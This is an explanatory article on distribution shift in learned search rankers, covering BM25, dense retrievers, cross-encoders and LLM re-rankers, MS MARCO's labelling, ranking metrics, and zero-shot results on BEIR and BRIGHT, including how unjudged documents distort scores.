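# Distribution shift in learned rankers

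## What does a learned ranker learn, and how can its data change?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that trained a model and the data it handles afterwards. In text search, the model is a learned ranker, which learns from labelled examples how to order documents by their relevance to a query. Web search engines, shop and library search, and systems that fetch passages for a chatbot to answer from all use learned rankers. Many of these rankers learned from a single collection of questions that people typed into Microsoft's Bing. People then use them to search medical papers, court files, text in other languages or recent news, and the results are often worse than the rankers' scores on the Bing questions suggest. How much worse depends on the kind of ranker and on what has changed.

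### From a query to a ranked list

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage that answers it is about the actor Sala Baker, who is known for playing the villain Sauron.

Most search systems handle such a query in two stages. Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank*, describe a retrieval algorithm that picks a small set of promising documents from the whole collection, followed by a ranking function, often far slower, that orders them. Before neural networks took over the second stage, it was typically a forest of decision trees that used hundreds of hand-made statistics about each query and document. If the first stage misses a document, the second stage never scores it and cannot recover it.

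BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, is a common first stage and the usual baseline. It looks only at words that occur in both query and document. As Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give it, each shared word contributes the product of two quantities:

rarity = log( (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5) )

frequency = tf × (k₁ + 1) / ( tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × l / L) )

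N is the number of documents in the collection, df the number that contain the word, tf the number of times it occurs in this document, l the document's length and L the average length. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word found in 100 of them has a rarity of about 11.4, and a word found in a million has 2.1. Each further occurrence of a word in a document adds less to the score. With k₁ at 0.9, a common setting, one occurrence in a document of average length counts 1.0, ten count 1.74, and the total always stays below 1.9. BM25 needs no relevance labels, only values for k₁ and b. The Sauron passage scores for "lord" and "rings" but not for "bad" or "guy", which it doesn't contain.

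A dense retriever can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Karpukhin and colleagues built one, DPR, from two copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. One copy turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for a passage. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors. Since a passage's vector does not depend on the question, DPR computes all 21 million passage vectors in advance. At query time it only encodes the question and looks up the nearest passage vectors. "Bad guy" and "villain" can end up close together even though they share no words. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, DPR's first 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of the questions, against 59.1% for BM25. DPR's weakness is that it has to fit a whole passage into one vector, whose position relative to the query depends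 on what the model learned in training.

Late interaction keeps more detail. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, store one vector for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each query token the model finds the most similar token in the document, and it then adds up these best similarities:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ( qᵢ · dⱼ )

*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) explains the sum as a soft form of keyword matching. If the similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, the score would be the number of query tokens that the document contains. The summing step has no trainable parameters, so training changes only the vectors. A system can still compute the document vectors in advance, though it has to store many more of them. As a re-ranker, ColBERT ran more than 170 times faster than the existing BERT-based models.

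Those slower models are cross-encoders. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, joined the query and one candidate passage into a single sequence of at most 512 tokens, passed it through BERT, and trained a final layer to output the probability that the passage is relevant. Every word of the query can influence how the network represents every word of the passage, which neither of the two vector methods allows. But the network can't process passages before the query arrives, so re-ranking a thousand candidates from BM25 takes a thousand passes. On Bing's questions, re-ranking raised BM25's score from 16.7 to 36.5 on a 100-point scale that reflects how high the first relevant passage ranks, a gain large enough that many others copied the approach.

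Large-model re-rankers use a bigger language model in the same position. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) divides them by how many documents the model compares at once. A pointwise re-ranker such as MonoT5 takes the query and one document and converts the probability of a word like "true" into a score. A pairwise one takes two documents and chooses the more relevant, and a document's final score is its number of wins, plus half a point for each tie. Comparing all pairs among 100 candidates takes 4,950 calls, although sorting methods need fewer. A listwise re-ranker takes several documents together and outputs their identifiers in a new order. A long candidate list may not fit into one prompt, so the listwise system RankGPT moves a window along it. Listwise methods are the most sensitive to the order of the input documents.

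Some large-model re-rankers are not learned rankers in the strict sense. RankZephyr, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained on orderings that GPT-4 produced. RankGPT only prompts a general model and uses no ranking labels. A change in the data can hurt both, but only RankZephyr was trained on ranking examples that the new data can differ from.

### Where the scores come from

A relevance label records whether a document answers a query, sometimes with a grade in between. A human judge or a language model may assign the label, or a search company may infer it from clicks. Even careful human labels are opinions. Lin and colleagues cite 60% as the usual overlap between two assessors, with studies ranging from about 30% to above 70%. For example, one assessor may accept a document about grizzlies for a query about black bear attacks, and another may not. These disagreements have little effect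 on comparisons between systems, because the ranking of a group of systems hardly depends on whose labels the test uses.

Labels mostly say which documents are right. To learn a ranking, a model also needs wrong ones, known as negatives. Dense retrievers usually train on a contrastive loss, which sets the labelled passage against several negatives for the same query:

loss = −log( e^s⁺ / ( e^s⁺ + Σ e^s⁻ ) )

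Here s⁺ is the score of the labelled passage and each s⁻ is the score of a negative. Suppose the labelled passage scores 5 and two negatives score 3 and 1. The fraction is then 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. The next training step pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share of the total, which is 0.117 for the negative at 3 and 0.016 for the one at 1, so the higher-scoring negative gets about seven times the correction. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself, and the model learns differences between the scores of passages for the same query.

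The choice of negatives determines which differences a ranker learns. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions and used the other 127 questions' passages as negatives for each question. The answer appeared in the first five results for 55.8% of the development questions. When they added, for each question, one passage that BM25 ranked high but that did not contain the answer, the figure rose to 65.8%. A passage about another question is easy to reject on topic alone, but the BM25 passage shares most of the question's words, so the model has to rely on other differences to reject it.

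Hard negatives are risky because some of them are good answers that nobody labelled. *RocketQA* (2020) uses "denoised" negatives, filtered to remove likely good answers, and also uses a cross-encoder to label more data. The dense retriever then learns to reproduce some of the cross-encoder's outputs, presumably including its errors.

### MS MARCO, the usual source

Most of this work uses the MS MARCO collection. In *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled queries from Bing's logs and used a classifier to keep only questions, which removed, for instance, queries from people who only wanted to reach a certain website. Bing supplied about ten passages for each question. Human editors wrote an answer from these passages and marked the ones they had used, and these marks later became relevance labels. The passages for all the questions were combined into the collection to search,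 which has 8,841,823 passages averaging 56 words. The training set holds 532,761 labelled pairs for 502,939 queries, or 1.06 labels per query. A typical query has six words. Just over half of the original questions ask for a description or explanation, and a quarter ask for a number.

The editors did not have to mark every passage that answered the question, and they saw only Bing's ten. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and Yan, 2021) reports that 94% of the queries in the development set have exactly one known relevant passage. The researchers suspected that modern rankers were finding better ones, so they had crowd workers compare each labelled passage with the top result of a neural ranker. The comparisons supported their concern that MS MARCO may no longer capture real improvements. Incomplete labelling also affects the ready-made negatives, which are unlabelled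 BM25 results that no editor confirmed were irrelevant.

*The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) notes that every passage is in the collection because Bing returned it for one of the dataset's own queries, possibly a test query. This is unusual because an ordinary search system has its documents before anyone knows what people will ask.

A ranker trained on MS MARCO therefore learns something narrower than relevance in general. It learns to favour the kind of passage that an editor would have chosen from Bing's first ten for a short English question. Much of this should carry over to other searches, but the way people collect labels can skew the results considerably. In SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage that answers it, so the two share many words. BM25 beat DPR on SQuAD, with the answer among its first 20 passages for 68.8% of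 questions against DPR's 63.2%, even though DPR had trained on that dataset. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this to the shared wording and to the dataset's narrow range, since its questions come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles.

### Scoring a ranking

Recall@k and MRR@10 are common measures in research on rankers. Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first k results. It suits first-stage retrieval, where order matters little as long as the re-ranker receives the right documents. MRR@10, the official measure for MS MARCO passages, is an average over all queries. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant document, or 0 if there is none in the first ten results. Nogueira and Cho's score of 36.5 is an MRR@10 of 0.365 multiplied by 100.

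nDCG@10 takes account of every relevant document in the first ten and of how relevant each one is. A document with grade g at rank i adds

( 2^g − 1 ) / log₂( i + 1 )

to the total, and the score is this total divided by the highest total that any ordering could reach. Suppose a query has a single relevant document, of grade 1, and the ranker puts it third. It adds 1 / log₂(4), which is 0.5. The ideal ranking has it first, where it would add 1 / log₂(2), or 1. The nDCG@10 is 0.5. For the same list the reciprocal rank is 0.33, recall@10 is 1 and recall@2 is 0.

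Top positions matter even more when documents are graded. Say a query has one excellent document of grade 3 and one marginal document of grade 1, and the ranker puts the marginal one first. The total is 1 + 7 / log₂(3) = 5.42. The reverse order would give 7 + 1 / log₂(3) = 7.63, so the score is 5.42 / 7.63 = 0.71. Swapping the top two documents therefore lowers the score by 0.29, usually described in the field as 29 points, where a point is 0.01.

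Scores from the 2019 Deep Learning track at TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, give a sense of realistic values. The track's 43 queries use the MS MARCO passages, but assessors made about 215 judgments per query. Abdallah and colleagues list an nDCG@10 of 0.705 for a BERT cross-encoder and 0.743 for RankLLaMA, a re-ranker built on a model with 7 billion parameters. The gap is modest given the difference in model size, at least on queries close to the training data.

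Lin and colleagues call it "entirely meaningless" to compare such scores across test collections, because the documents and the difficulty of the queries differ. A ranker's source is the data it trained on, and its target is the data on which people use or test it. If a ranker reaches 0.70 on its source and 0.45 on a medical target, the 25-point difference does not measure the loss caused by the shift, since the medical queries might be harder for any system. Estimating that loss requires a second ranker on the same target, such as BM25 or a model trained on the target's own labels. Much of the evidence comes from testing rankers zero-shot, meaning without any training labels from the target, and comparing them with BM25, as Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) do for 18 datasets in *BEIR*.

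### Three things that can change

Every labelled example consists of a query, a document and a relevance value. The probability of meeting a particular example splits into three factors:

p(query, document, relevance) = p(query) × p(document | query) × p(relevance | query, document)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any data. The factor p(query) depends on who is searching and for what. The factor p(document | query) describes which documents are candidates for that query. It depends on the collection and, for a re-ranker, on the retriever that supplies the candidates. The factor p(relevance | query, document) is the probability that the document answers the query.

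All three affect a trained model. *COCO-DR* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) writes the training loss of a dense retriever as an average over queries, relevant documents for each query, and negatives. By Bayes' rule, the relevant documents for a query occur in proportion to p(document | query) × p(relevant | query, document). A frequent type of query contributes many terms to the average and a rare type few, so errors on the rare type add little to the loss.

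Covariate shift is a change in p(query) or p(document | query) while p(relevance | query, document) stays the same. The name comes from statistics, where covariates are a model's inputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. In search, the queries can shift with the seasons. Customers on a garden centre's website ask about frost in November and tomatoes in May. Frost queries are rarer in May, but the page on frost protection is just as relevant to them. The documents can also change. If the shop adds thousands of technical data sheets from its suppliers, the old queries start to return candidates written in a style that was absent from the ranker's training data.

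Concept shift is a change in p(relevance | query, document), meaning that the same document becomes relevant to the same query or stops being relevant to it. This can happen over time, which makes old labels wrong. Someone who types "tax return deadline" wants this year's date, so last year's page was a correct answer then but is harmful now, even though neither the query nor the page has changed. Concept shift can also happen between settings, because a query doesn't fully express what its author needs. A question typed into a general search engine calls for an answer, but on a forum that checks whether somebody has asked it before, the relevant document is another question.

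Research on classifiers also distinguishes prior probability shift, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes as a change in how common each class is. On its own, this shift affects a ranker less than a classifier. If relevant documents for a query become rarer but look the same as before, the odds of relevance fall by the same factor for every candidate, and the best order stays the same.

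Real moves from one search task to another rarely fit a single definition of shift. Yu and colleagues compared the BEIR datasets with MS MARCO, using word frequencies for documents and the mix of nine intent types for queries. Their similarity score divides what two frequency distributions share by what they cover together. It averaged 34.6% for documents and 32.4% for queries, and a score of about a third means that two distributions have roughly half their mass in common. Queries and documents therefore both shift, but counts of words and query types cannot show whether the meaning of relevance shifts as well.

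Covariate shift can sound harmless, given that every correct answer stays correct. A small calculation shows otherwise. Suppose a ranker gets 10% of factual queries wrong and 40% of medical ones. If nine queries in ten are factual, its average error is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%.

Now a hospital adopts it, and nine queries in ten are medical:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 37%.

The model and its error on each kind of query stay the same. The 24 extra points are the change in the mix, 0.8, times the 30-point gap between the two error rates. If the gap were zero, no change in the mix could raise the average error. A single average measured on the source hides this gap, so a model can score well on MS MARCO and still do poorly on a type of question that was rare there.

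The calculation doesn't show whether a better ranker was possible. Medical queries may be so ambiguous that any system would fail on 40% of them. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that covariate shift can make a classifier perform worse than the best achievable unless it was already the best possible classifier for every input. No ranker in use comes near that condition, so some of the 37% is probably avoidable, though we can't determine how much from the average alone.

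Concept shift can raise a ranker's error even when the mix of queries stays the same. In the web search example, where nine queries in ten are factual, if the correct answer changes for one factual query in five and the ranker keeps returning the old one, its error on factual queries rises from 10% to 28%, assuming its earlier mistakes are still mistakes. Its average error rises from 13% to 29.2%. The two kinds of shift also need different fixes. In the hospital example, the old medical labels are still correct, so giving them more weight in training may help. The old labels for the changed factual queries are now wrong, so giving them more weight would make the ranker worse.

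## How much do rankers lose on unseen domains?

Before 2021, most researchers trained a ranker on a large dataset such as MS MARCO and tested it on other queries from the same dataset, where it easily beat BM25. Thakur and colleagues then tested the same kinds of ranker on the BEIR benchmark, using datasets the rankers had not been trained on. Several that had beaten BM25 by a wide margin on MS MARCO did worse than BM25 on these datasets. Newer models have recovered much of that loss. The best re-rankers of 2026 are well ahead of BM25 on BEIR's datasets, but some strong ones still make the results worse when a query requires reasoning.

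### BEIR's design and results

BEIR has 18 English datasets from nine tasks. Some tasks are close to web search, such as finding a Wikipedia passage that answers a question. Others are further from it, such as finding the papers that a scientific article cites, or evidence for or against a claim. The collections range from about 3,600 documents to 15 million, and average query length ranges from three words to about 190. The labels come from crowd workers, experts and online communities. Thakur and colleagues wanted this variety so that no single way of labelling would decide the results.

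They ran ten systems without training any of them on human labels from the target datasets. Most were trained on MS MARCO. The exception was DPR, which was trained on four question-answering datasets, and one of these, Natural Questions, is also among the 18. They ran BM25 with its default settings. For the cross-encoder, they tried 14 public models and kept the one with the best MS MARCO score, a small six-layer network that re-ranked BM25's top 100 results. ANCE and TAS-B are dense retrievers. ANCE takes its hard negatives from its own search results during training, and TAS-B learns partly from the scores of a cross-encoder and of ColBERT.

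| System | MS MARCO | BioASQ | Touché | Average of the targets, relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.465 | 0.367 | |
| DPR | 0.177 | 0.127 | 0.131 | −47.7% |
| ANCE | 0.388 | 0.306 | 0.240 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | 0.383 | 0.162 | −2.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | 0.474 | 0.202 | +2.5% |
| BM25 + cross-encoder | 0.413 | 0.523 | 0.271 | +11% |

All scores are nDCG@10. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions over almost 15 million scientific texts, and Touché consists of searches for arguments on disputed issues. TAS-B scored 18 points higher than BM25 on MS MARCO, 8 points lower on BioASQ, and less than half as high on Touché. The percentages are the paper's own. Averaging its published scores gives slightly different figures, such as −2.0% for TAS-B and +12.5% for the cross-encoder, but the order of the systems is the same.

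These averages combine large gains with large losses. TAS-B beat BM25 on eight of the 18 datasets, ColBERT on nine and the cross-encoder on 16. On Natural Questions, TAS-B scored 0.463 zero-shot, almost as much as DPR, which was trained on that dataset and scored 0.474. The cross-encoder scored 0.533. So a ranker can move to a new dataset with little or no visible loss, at least when the new queries are also questions that people typed into a web search engine. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) warns against reading much into this case. Scores on Natural Questions follow those on the MS MARCO-based TREC track more closely than scores on any other BEIR dataset do, so they are weak evidence of how a ranker will perform on more distant targets.

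The size of a loss also depends on how BM25 is set up. Kamalloo and colleagues compared an index that keeps title and body separate with one that joins them. Joining them raised BM25 from 0.465 to 0.522 on BioASQ and from 0.367 to 0.442 on Touché, but lowered it from 0.753 to 0.651 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The average hardly changed. TAS-B's deficit on BioASQ is therefore 8 points or 14, depending on which index BM25 uses. Some of the dense retrievers' deficit also comes from holes, which are unjudged documents that count as irrelevant.

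### Why MS MARCO scores predicted so little

On MS MARCO, only 2.5 points separated ANCE, TAS-B, ColBERT and the cross-encoder. On the targets, they ranged from 7.4% below BM25 to 11% above it. SPARTA, which uses BERT to learn how much each word should count, scored slightly higher than docT5query on MS MARCO (0.351 to 0.338) but much lower on the targets. There, SPARTA averaged 20.3% below BM25 and docT5query 1.6% above it.

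MS MARCO's test queries and passages come from the same source as its training data, so learning patterns that hold only for Bing's questions raises a ranker's score, as does learning patterns that hold for all text search. BM25 wasn't trained on MS MARCO, so it had no such advantage to lose. docT5query had little to lose because it only adds model-written queries to each document and still uses BM25 for scoring.

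TAS-B and ANCE show how a test on the source domain can miss a weakness. They are 2 points apart on MS MARCO but 17 apart on TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about COVID-19, where TAS-B scored 0.481 and ANCE 0.654. The median length of TAS-B's top ten results there was ten words, against 160 for ANCE. Favoring very short texts probably does little harm on MS MARCO, where the passages are short, so the MS MARCO score did not reveal the problem.

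### Size, pretraining and architecture

A common explanation for these results was that the dot product of two vectors is too simple a comparison to carry over to new domains. Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* by enlarging the network while keeping its output vector at 768 numbers. Their dense retriever, GTR, comes in four sizes from 110 million to 4.8 billion parameters. It learns first from two billion question-answer pairs from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, and then from MS MARCO. The researchers also trained versions with only one of the two stages, to separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. The table gives the average nDCG@10 on the 18 BEIR targets, where BM25 scored 0.423.

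| Training | 110M parameters | 4.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs only | 0.295 | 0.332 |
| MS MARCO only | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| Both | 0.416 | 0.458 |

The larger network adds about 4 points in every row. Pretraining on question-answer pairs adds about 3 points at either size, so the two gains are nearly independent. On MS MARCO, the same increase in size added only 2.2 points to the fully trained model. Removing the MS MARCO labels has by far the largest effect, lowering the score by 12 points or more. Training on MS MARCO's Bing questions evidently helps a ranker on other domains, even if it helps less there than on MS MARCO.

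The number of labels mattered much less than their origin. With a tenth of the MS MARCO training queries, the largest GTR scored 0.465, slightly more than with all of them. When Ni and colleagues trained the 335-million-parameter model on Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO, its score dropped from 0.445 to 0.379, a bigger loss than the whole gain from increasing model size. Natural Questions has 130,000 pairs, more than a tenth of MS MARCO, so its smaller size can't explain the drop. A likelier explanation is that it covers only Wikipedia.

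Making GTR larger did not improve its score on every dataset. On TREC-COVID, its score fell from 0.539 to 0.501 as the model grew. On BioASQ, its score rose from 0.271 to 0.324 but was still 14 points below BM25's. Even the largest version trailed BM25 by more than 2 points on five of the 18 datasets.

Ni and colleagues had shown that a dense retriever can improve considerably without a larger vector, but not that it can match a cross-encoder, which reads query and document together. *In Defense of Cross-Encoders for Zero-Shot Retrieval* (Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2022) compared the cross-encoder monoT5 with two dense retrievers: GTR, which uses the same underlying language model as monoT5, and SGPT, which is built on a GPT-style model. All three were trained on MS MARCO, and monoT5 re-ranked BM25's top 1,000 results.

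| Model | Parameters | MS MARCO (MRR@10) | BEIR targets (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | | 0.187 | 0.432 |
| monoT5 | 60M | 0.356 | 0.425 |
| monoT5 | 220M | 0.381 | 0.478 |
| monoT5 | 3B | 0.398 | 0.532 |
| GTR | 4.8B | 0.388 | 0.458 |
| SGPT | 5.8B | 0.335 | 0.490 |

The largest GTR is one point behind the largest monoT5 on MS MARCO and more than seven behind on the targets, where even the 220-million-parameter monoT5 beats it. Increasing monoT5's size fiftyfold added 4 points on MS MARCO and almost 11 on the targets. SGPT is the weakest trained model on MS MARCO but the second best on the targets. Rosa and colleagues suspect that its wider vectors, of 4,096 numbers, help it make use of its size, although SGPT also differs from GTR in its base model.

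Rosa and colleagues tested whether a re-ranker's robustness comes from BM25, when BM25 supplies its candidates, by giving monoT5 candidates from a GTR model instead. Across eight datasets, the average was 0.496 with either first stage, so the advantage seems to lie in the re-ranker. On Touché, however, the 3-billion-parameter monoT5 scored 0.299, below BM25's 0.442.

A single-stage system can also keep some of the robustness of word matching. For each text, SPLADE assigns learned weights to the words in its vocabulary, including related words the text doesn't contain, and compares texts by these weights. In the reproduction by Kamalloo and colleagues, it averaged 0.477 on BEIR, against 0.448 for the dense retriever Contriever, 0.429 for BM25 and 0.424 for TAS-B. SPLADE scored below BM25 only on Touché and Signal-1M, a set of tweets. Kamalloo and colleagues still concluded that none of the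 trained models they tested could yet replace BM25, because each did substantially worse on at least one dataset.

Newer comparisons of re-rankers show the same effect of size. In tests by Abdallah and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter version of RankT5, a re-ranker similar to monoT5, scored lower than the base version on the 2019 TREC track, which uses MS MARCO data (0.711 against 0.721), but higher on average over eight BEIR datasets (0.517 against 0.493). Anyone selecting a model size by MS MARCO results alone would have had no reason to choose the larger one.

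A large model does much worse if it hasn't been trained for ranking. In *RankSteer*, Wang, Chen and Verberne (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, to judge one document at a time on the same eight datasets. Its average ranged from 0.391 to 0.460, depending on how they turned its output into a score, compared with 0.436 for BM25. In Abdallah and colleagues' tests, monoT5 averages 0.514 on these datasets, at least 5 points higher than Llama, although it has only 3 billion parameters and was trained on labels from a different domain.

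### Current scores and BRIGHT

The large embedding models of 2025 and 2026 are dense retrievers built on language models with billions of parameters, and are trained on many datasets at once. They score well on the usual benchmarks. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) lists an average of 0.641 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B on ten retrieval datasets, several of them from BEIR. But these results are no longer zero-shot in the 2021 sense, because many BEIR tasks overlap with the models' training data, as *ZeroGR* (2025) points out.

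The same model scores 0.163 on BRIGHT, a newer and harder benchmark. *QReason* (2026) describes BRIGHT as 1,384 real queries from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding, whose relevant documents don't obviously match the query in wording or topic. The right document for a mathematical problem, for example, may explain the theorem needed to solve it. BM25 scores 0.145 on BRIGHT according to *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), so the general embedding model scores only 0.018 higher.

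A larger general model doesn't solve the problem. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports BRIGHT scores of 0.140 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 0.165 for E5-Mistral-7B and 0.114 for the much smaller BGE-M3. Contriever, which had beaten BM25 on BEIR, scores 0.111 in *GEM* (2026), below BM25's 0.148. ReasonIR-8B, which was trained for queries that need reasoning, scores 0.244 in the same comparison. That is about 10 points more than Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has as many parameters, and it suggests that the kind of training matters more than size on BRIGHT. The two scores come from separate evaluations, so the exact gap is uncertain.

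Re-rankers show a similar split. *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared many of them on the TREC tracks of 2019 to 2023, which use MS MARCO passages, and on three groups of other datasets. One of these, R2MED, contains medical queries that need reasoning.

| Re-ranker | TREC, 2019–2023 | Seven BEIR datasets | BRIGHT | R2MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0.393 | 0.437 | 0.306 | 0.247 |
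| RankZephyr-7B | 0.621 | 0.529 | 0.267 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.272 | 0.370 |
| DecisionRank-1.7B | 0.639 | 0.567 | 0.341 | 0.385 |
| DecisionRank-8B | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.369 | 0.436 |

On the BEIR datasets, all four re-rankers improve on the BM25 first stage by 9 to 14 points. On BRIGHT, RankZephyr and Qwen3-Reranker make the first-stage ranking worse. That ranking was hard to improve because ReasonIR-8B produced it using queries that GPT-4 had expanded with its reasoning, while the re-rankers received only the original queries. DecisionRank still improved the ranking under the same conditions.

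DecisionRank scores up to 100 candidates in a single pass and was trained to imitate the rankings of a model with 27 billion parameters. Its training set had 10,000 MS MARCO queries and 6,000 synthetic ones that call for reasoning. BRIGHT was therefore probably closer to its training data than to that of RankZephyr, which learned from MS MARCO queries. With the same training data, going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters added 0.5 points on the TREC tracks, 1.3 on BEIR, 2.8 on BRIGHT and 5.1 on R2MED. As with GTR and monoT5, the extra parameters helped most away from MS MARCO. However, size does not reliably predict ranking quality between models with different training. The smallest DecisionRank beats ERank-32B, which is almost 20 times as large, by about 2 points on the BEIR datasets.

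*Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) tested 31 systems on 35 test sets at the end of November 2026. Two commercial re-rankers, Voyage Rerank 3 and Cohere Rerank 4 Pro, each averaged 0.540, as did Perplexity Decider v1.2, a decision model. Decision models are general models that answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities and write no text. Gruber just asked Decider whether each passage was relevant. On BEIR, the best dedicated re-rankers led the decision models by about 2 points, but on BRIGHT, 17 of the 22 decision-model setups beat the best dedicated re-ranker.

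A plausible explanation is that training for relevance helps most on queries like those in the training data. Vendors don't publish that data, so the result can't confirm or rule this out. Gruber also cites a cleaner comparison between a dedicated re-ranker and a decision model built on the same base model. The re-ranker leads by 5 to 29 points at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, but the two tie at 27 billion. If this holds more widely, very large models need ranking labels much less than smaller ones do.

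### Does a broader training mixture help?

The effect of a broader set of labels is harder to isolate than that of size or pretraining, because most models trained on broad mixtures also differ from older ones in size and base model. GTR did worse with Natural Questions, which suggests that a narrow source of labels does harm, but this doesn't show that adding more datasets to MS MARCO helps.

Broader training has no apparent advantage among small re-rankers. BGE-reranker-base, with 278 million parameters, was trained on a wider range of retrieval tasks than MS MARCO, while monoT5-base, with 220 million, was trained on MS MARCO. In Abdallah and colleagues' tests on seven BEIR datasets, BGE-reranker-base averages 0.468 and monoT5-base averages 0.510. Broader training didn't make up for the other differences between the two, but the comparison doesn't show that it was harmful, because they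 have different base models.

Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, compared the same BGE model with two MS MARCO cross-encoders on a related task. A semantic cache stores a chatbot's past answers and reuses one when a new query is close enough to an old one. The task is thus to match queries to queries, not queries to documents in a collection. Requests to pause a subscription and to cancel it look alike, for instance, but need different answers. In doubtful cases, a cross-encoder reads the new query together with the old query's stored answer and scores whether the answer fits. (One of the datasets has no answers, so there it reads the old question instead.)

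The study evaluates these scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct match scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On matches between queries from search logs, a six-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO reached 0.617. A twelve-layer version trained on the same data reached 0.621, and the BGE model reached 0.620. The researchers computed no confidence intervals for these figures and advise against treating such small differences as real.

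They then trained the six-layer model on 60,398 labelled pairs from the first 70% of the doubtful matches and tested it on the remaining 30%, where its AUC rose from 0.598 to 0.712. Its AUC also rose from 0.721 to 0.879 on a dataset of chatbot conversations and from 0.631 to 0.739 on question pairs from Quora.

The result doesn't contradict the gains from size in GTR and monoT5, because Xin and Abouelseoud compared small models with slightly larger ones, none of them near the billions of parameters at which those gains were greatest. They show that, for models small enough to run on every doubtful match, training on labels from the target domain helped far more than switching to a different off-the-shelf model. But on the search queries, training on 500 pairs or fewer made the model slightly worse, and the benefit appeared only at about 1,000.

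Training on a few thousand labels from the target domain can still make a ranker worse if that domain is changing. On customer-support messages to Amazon, training on the earlier part of the stream raised AUC on the later part from 0.666 to 0.722. On messages to the telecoms company Comcast, it lowered AUC from 0.864 to 0.678. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute the drop to a shift between the two periods, when the share of doubtful matches whose answer could be reused rose from 1.0% to 5.2%.

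## How far can held-out scores be trusted?

A held-out test is meant to show how a ranker will perform on data it has not seen. To do this, the test needs labels for the documents the ranker retrieves, including those that older systems would not have retrieved. The ranker's training data must not include the test data or anything closely related to it. The labels must also still separate better rankings from worse ones after researchers have spent years comparing systems on the same queries. Public test sets often fail to meet at least one of these requirements. Some of these failures overstate the loss from distribution shift, and others understate it.

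### Documents that nobody judged

TREC-COVID has 50 queries and 171,332 documents, which makes about 8.6 million query-document pairs, too many to read. The usual solution is pooling, in which the organisers merge the top results of several search systems into one pool per query, and assessors judge only the pool. TREC-COVID has 66,336 judgments, which is a lot by BEIR's standards but under 1% of the pairs. Scoring treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

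A hole, or unjudged result, lowers nDCG@10 more the higher it ranks. Suppose a query has at least ten equally relevant documents and a ranker's first ten results are all relevant. The nDCG@10 should be 1, but it drops to 0.78 if nobody judged the first result and to 0.94 if nobody judged the tenth.

Missing relevance judgments distort comparisons mainly when some rankers have more of them than others, which can happen because a judging pool contains only documents that earlier systems could find. Thakur and colleagues note that BioASQ's candidates came from term matching, and that seven of the eight techniques used to gather tweets for Signal-1M relied on shared words. A dense retriever that finds a good document worded differently from the query may get no credit for it.

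BEIR measured the effect of missing relevance judgments on TREC-COVID, where many different systems had contributed to the pool. The researchers counted the unjudged documents in each ranker's top ten, then judged the 980 missing query-document pairs themselves. They followed the original guidelines and did not know which ranker had found which document.

| System | Holes in the top ten | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
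|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| DPR | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| ColBERT | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| BM25 + cross-encoder | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |

ANCE had been level with BM25 and was now 6.7 points ahead. The cross-encoder gained almost nothing, because it only reorders BM25's results and assessors had already judged nearly all of those. The cross-encoder's lead over ANCE shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5, so on this dataset much of its apparent robustness came from incomplete labels.

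TAS-B had twice as many unjudged results as ANCE but gained slightly less when the missing labels were added, presumably because more of its unjudged results were irrelevant. Its deficit against BM25 fell from 17.5 points to 11.3, so about a third of the apparent loss was due to missing labels and the rest was real.

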